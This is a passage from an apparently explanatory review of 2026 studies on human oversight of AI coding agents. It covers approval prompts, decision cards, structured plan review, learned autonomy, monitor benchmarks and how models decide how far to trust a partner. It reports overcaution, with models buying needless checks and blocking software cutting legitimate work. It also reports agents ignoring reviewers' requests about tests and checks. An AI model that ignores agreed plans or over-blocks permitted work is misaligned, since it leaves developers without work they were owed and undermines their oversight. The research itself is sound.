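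The consequence view depends on the accuracy of the statement it contains, and in this experiment the statements were correct. The software meant to produce such statements traces which files came from which, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause over-reliance, and they recommend testing whether reviewers notice bad ones.

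The same software can also block actions without asking anyone, like the automated permission check in Anthropic's coding agent. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the agent, blocking cut the attacked runs in which an unsafe action went through from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks (83.3%), down from 104. But when the software had incomplete records and blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

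### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

Approval prompts don't cover the many choices an agent makes without needing permission. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a side panel called Sidecar that points out such choices to the user while the agent is still working.

They began by interviewing 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. These users couldn't tell how long a run would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But watching felt like wasted time, and most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media, which often held their attention longer than they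 had intended. One regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

Sidecar reads the agent's account and produces *decision cards*, which point out choices that the user's request left open. For example, if a user asks for an app to organize a shared meal, a card might identify the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes and show the code. Other cards suggest ideas to explore. Users can also ask questions in the panel without interrupting the agent.

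Sixteen people made small web apps or short videos with and without Sidecar, using Gemini 3.7 Flash or Google's video model Veo 3.1. The typical wait lasted a little over a minute. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, they also felt less scattered and more involved in the work, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

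With Sidecar, six participants noticed unwanted choices during a run. One saw what kind of game the agent was building and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared. This is encouraging, but Pu and colleagues didn't measure how many unwanted choices people missed, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Sidecar made anyone's reliance more accurate. Many participants said they paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code, so they may have become less likely to notice a bad choice that never appeared on a card.

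A useful card also has to concern a decision the user wants to make. One designer saw cards about the app's algorithm, which she had deliberately left to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got the spacing and font. Other participants felt overloaded when suggestions came quickly or concerned steps too far ahead.

### Agreeing on plans and autonomy in advance

Developers can settle some choices before a run starts by reviewing the agent's plan, but they don't always review it carefully. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or let them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

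The tool Waypoint has the agent write its plan in a fixed format. The plan separates assumptions the agent found evidence for from those it merely asserts. It highlights unusual decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each phase with criteria that a test or a person can check. Developers can comment on a line, challenge an assumption or add a criterion, then send the plan back for revision. They don't have to confirm each assumption, because they could start clicking through the confirmations without thinking.

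Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5) or Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol). Review averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the time the agents spent on revisions. Developers made 83 separate comments or requests with Waypoint and 54 without it. These included 20 requests for tests or other evidence with Waypoint and 6 without it, and 15 corrections to what the software should do with Waypoint and 7 without it.

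Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help, and Felder and colleagues checked whether the agents had followed the requests developers made during the review. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Developers who read the plan and assume that the agent followed it, a shortcut that Dhanorkar and colleagues documented, therefore take a real risk. Six of the seven requests that agents did not follow in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, which would have helped the developer find other mistakes.

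It is less clear whether Waypoint improved developers' judgement about when to rely on the agent. They were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38) and trusted the tool more, but they did no better on a short comprehension quiz. Their extra confidence may have been justified, since the agents followed the Waypoint plans more faithfully, but the developers gave their ratings before the agents carried out the plans. The researchers also didn't plant bad plans to see whether developers would reject them. Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, as did 16 that agents produced without any plan. However, one implementation passed despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes, so the tests had gaps.

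Waypoint changes what developers review, whereas Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, try to adjust how often an agent asks for approval. In their survey of 21 software engineers, 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their coding agent, Hedwig, lets a developer set hard limits, such as never writing to a certain folder, which software enforces regardless of what the model proposes. For other actions, a simple statistical model learns from the developer's past approvals and refusals. It scores each proposed action using features such as the size of the change, the kind of code it affects and earlier test failures. In one demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note, and those below 0.20 required approval.

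Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 changes with simulated developers. Another model judged that a cautious developer would want to see four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code with written instructions asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer who wanted no interruptions, Hedwig still asked four times and Claude Code never did. The test had one run in each condition and no real users, so it illustrates the idea but provides little evidence of how well it would work.

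Learning from approvals also has a risk that tests with simulated developers can't reveal. An approval is evidence that an action was safe only if someone looked at the action. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. A system that learned from those sessions could treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust, and ask even less often. Hedwig is partly protected because it also records how carefully developers review changes, and approvals don't loosen its hard limits. Failed tests are better evidence than approvals and could safely count for more.

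### Software that points to evidence

Reviewers would have less to read if software could pick out the choices that matter and show the evidence for each. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark of how well models can do this. It has three parts with 100 examples each. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as graded by two other models, and the ranges cover all three models and both graders.

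| Part of the benchmark | What the monitor has to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Behaviour in the code that the researchers had deleted from the instructions | 22–47% |
| SilentSwap | The location of planted changes that contradict the instructions but pass the existing tests | 51–78% |
| FeedbackTrace | A choice in a real coding session that the user later objected to | 34–45% |

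These monitors already used a program that groups related evidence and links it to its sources. The program improved most scores, but most of the remaining misses, including all of those in the real coding sessions, occurred when the model had been shown the relevant evidence. The monitors' main difficulty was recognizing which choices mattered.

People in *Looks Fine to Me* had almost the opposite problem. They often failed to run a test that would expose a silent defect, but usually understood the result when they did. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks, but it suggests that software could help most by producing evidence for a person to interpret, even if its own verdict is unreliable.

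Monitors also raise false alarms. Sun and colleagues gave the same three models 50 coding sessions that contained a choice the user needed to know about and 50 that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that needed attention, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. Luna therefore warned about most sessions of either kind, while GLM-5.3 was much more selective but missed nearly half of the sessions that needed attention.

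Which monitor is better depends on the stakes. Suppose 2% of runs contain a harmful choice, a check costs $30 and a check finds 80% of the problems that are there. Ignoring the cost of the monitor itself, the average cost per run would be:

| Policy | If a missed problem costs $2,000 | If it costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $40 | $400 |
| Check everything | $38 | $110 |
| Check only what Luna flags | $35 | $124 |
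| Check only what GLM-5.3 flags | $28 | $232 |

At the lower stakes, GLM-5.3 is the better choice because it spares the user most of the unnecessary checks. At the higher stakes, neither monitor is good enough to justify skipping any checks.

A monitor can also improve the work before anyone sees it. Sun and colleagues added a review step to Codex and tried it on five research tasks built around known kinds of mistake. In one, a new version of a classifier got 90 of 120 validation examples right, compared with 86 for the original. Codex recommended the new version when it worked without the review step. With the review step, it checked where the new version's 80 extra training examples came from, found that 8 were from the validation set, told the user and kept the original. None of the professionals in Ma's study noticed a similar kind of leakage in their own work. Codex did each task only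 once with the review step and once without, so these cases show that such a review can catch mistakes but not how often it will.

### Can models do the relying themselves?

An agent that supervises another agent has to decide how far to rely on its partner's work, just as a person has to decide how far to rely on a monitor. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested how well seven models make this decision in 324 simulated scenarios. In each, the model made three choices in a row, such as whether to accept a partner's work, pay for a check, offer help or take over. The scenarios specified how the partner's reliability worked and what everything cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice.

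GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 74.7% for GPT-6 Luna and 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B. Most models checked too much. In 32 scenarios, no initial check was worth its price, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The models bought 108 needless checks in total. Of these, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved later decisions. Some models also skipped worthwhile checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where a check was worthwhile.

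Several models were also bad at learning about a partner through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more initially but revealed information that improved later decisions. Sol made that choice in all 15, Sonnet 5 in one and Haiku 4.5 in none. By saving money early, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 missed useful information, much as Gans's cautious users never discover that a model has improved.

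Giving the models exact probabilities for the partner's reliability didn't consistently help. In a smaller set of scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Telling a supervising model what its partner is good at may therefore help less than it seems.

Sol's score shows that a model can apply something like the checking rule almost perfectly when it knows how its partner's reliability works. Outside a simulation, the supervising model has to estimate that reliability, and the models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment overestimated even their own. Before relying on a supervising model, a user could plant known errors in some of the work and measure how many the model catches and how much good work it flags.

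### Does the extra effort defeat the purpose of delegation?

| Design | Best evidence | Effect on bad work | Effect on good work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | 214 people | Less over-reliance | Unclear from lower over-reliance alone | An extra step before each decision |
| Consequence-based approval | 80 people | Approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55% to 24% | Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86% | 17 more seconds per decision |
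| Decision cards | 16 people | Six people noticed unwanted choices during a run | No measure of good choices rejected | Twice the rated mental demand |
| Structured plan review | 16 developers | More corrections, which agents followed more often | No measure of good plans rejected | 10 more minutes per plan and 26% higher model costs for the implementation |
| Learned autonomy | Simulated developers | Asked about all four changes that needed review | Two to four needless interruptions | A history of careful decisions to learn from |
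| Evidence-finding monitor (GLM-5.3) | 100 coding sessions | Flagged 54% of sessions that needed attention | Flagged 16% of sessions that didn't | Missed problems and false alarms |

Consequence-based approval has the best evidence that it makes people more selective, although most of its benefit came from giving them more information. A monitor can be selective or flag nearly everything, depending on the model. The other designs make people more careful or more involved, but the evidence doesn't yet show that people using them reject the right work.

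All of these designs take some effort, and an agent that needs constant attention saves little time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that some supposed help just gives the user different work. When an agent writes both the code and its tests, for instance, the user has to check that the tests match what they wanted. But people don't seem to object to every interruption. Shukla and colleagues cite an experiment with 48 people in which 81% preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end.

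Under the checking rule, a check is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. A design that slows checking must therefore catch enough extra errors to justify the added time, or apply only where errors are likely or serious.

Waypoint adds ten minutes of review per task. If a developer's time costs $90 an hour, the longer review and the higher model costs come to about $16. The extra review is worthwhile if it prevents an error in more than about one task in 130 when a missed error costs $2,000, or about one in 13 when it costs $200. The developers' preferences fit this reasoning. Fourteen of the 16 said that Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, while one would still use the ordinary planning mode for a small bug fix.

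People can put more effort into each important decision without increasing their total effort. At the median times in Hossain's experiment, a person would need almost 14 minutes to answer 50 conventional prompts. If software could safely settle 45 of them, the person could review the other five with the consequence view in less than three minutes.
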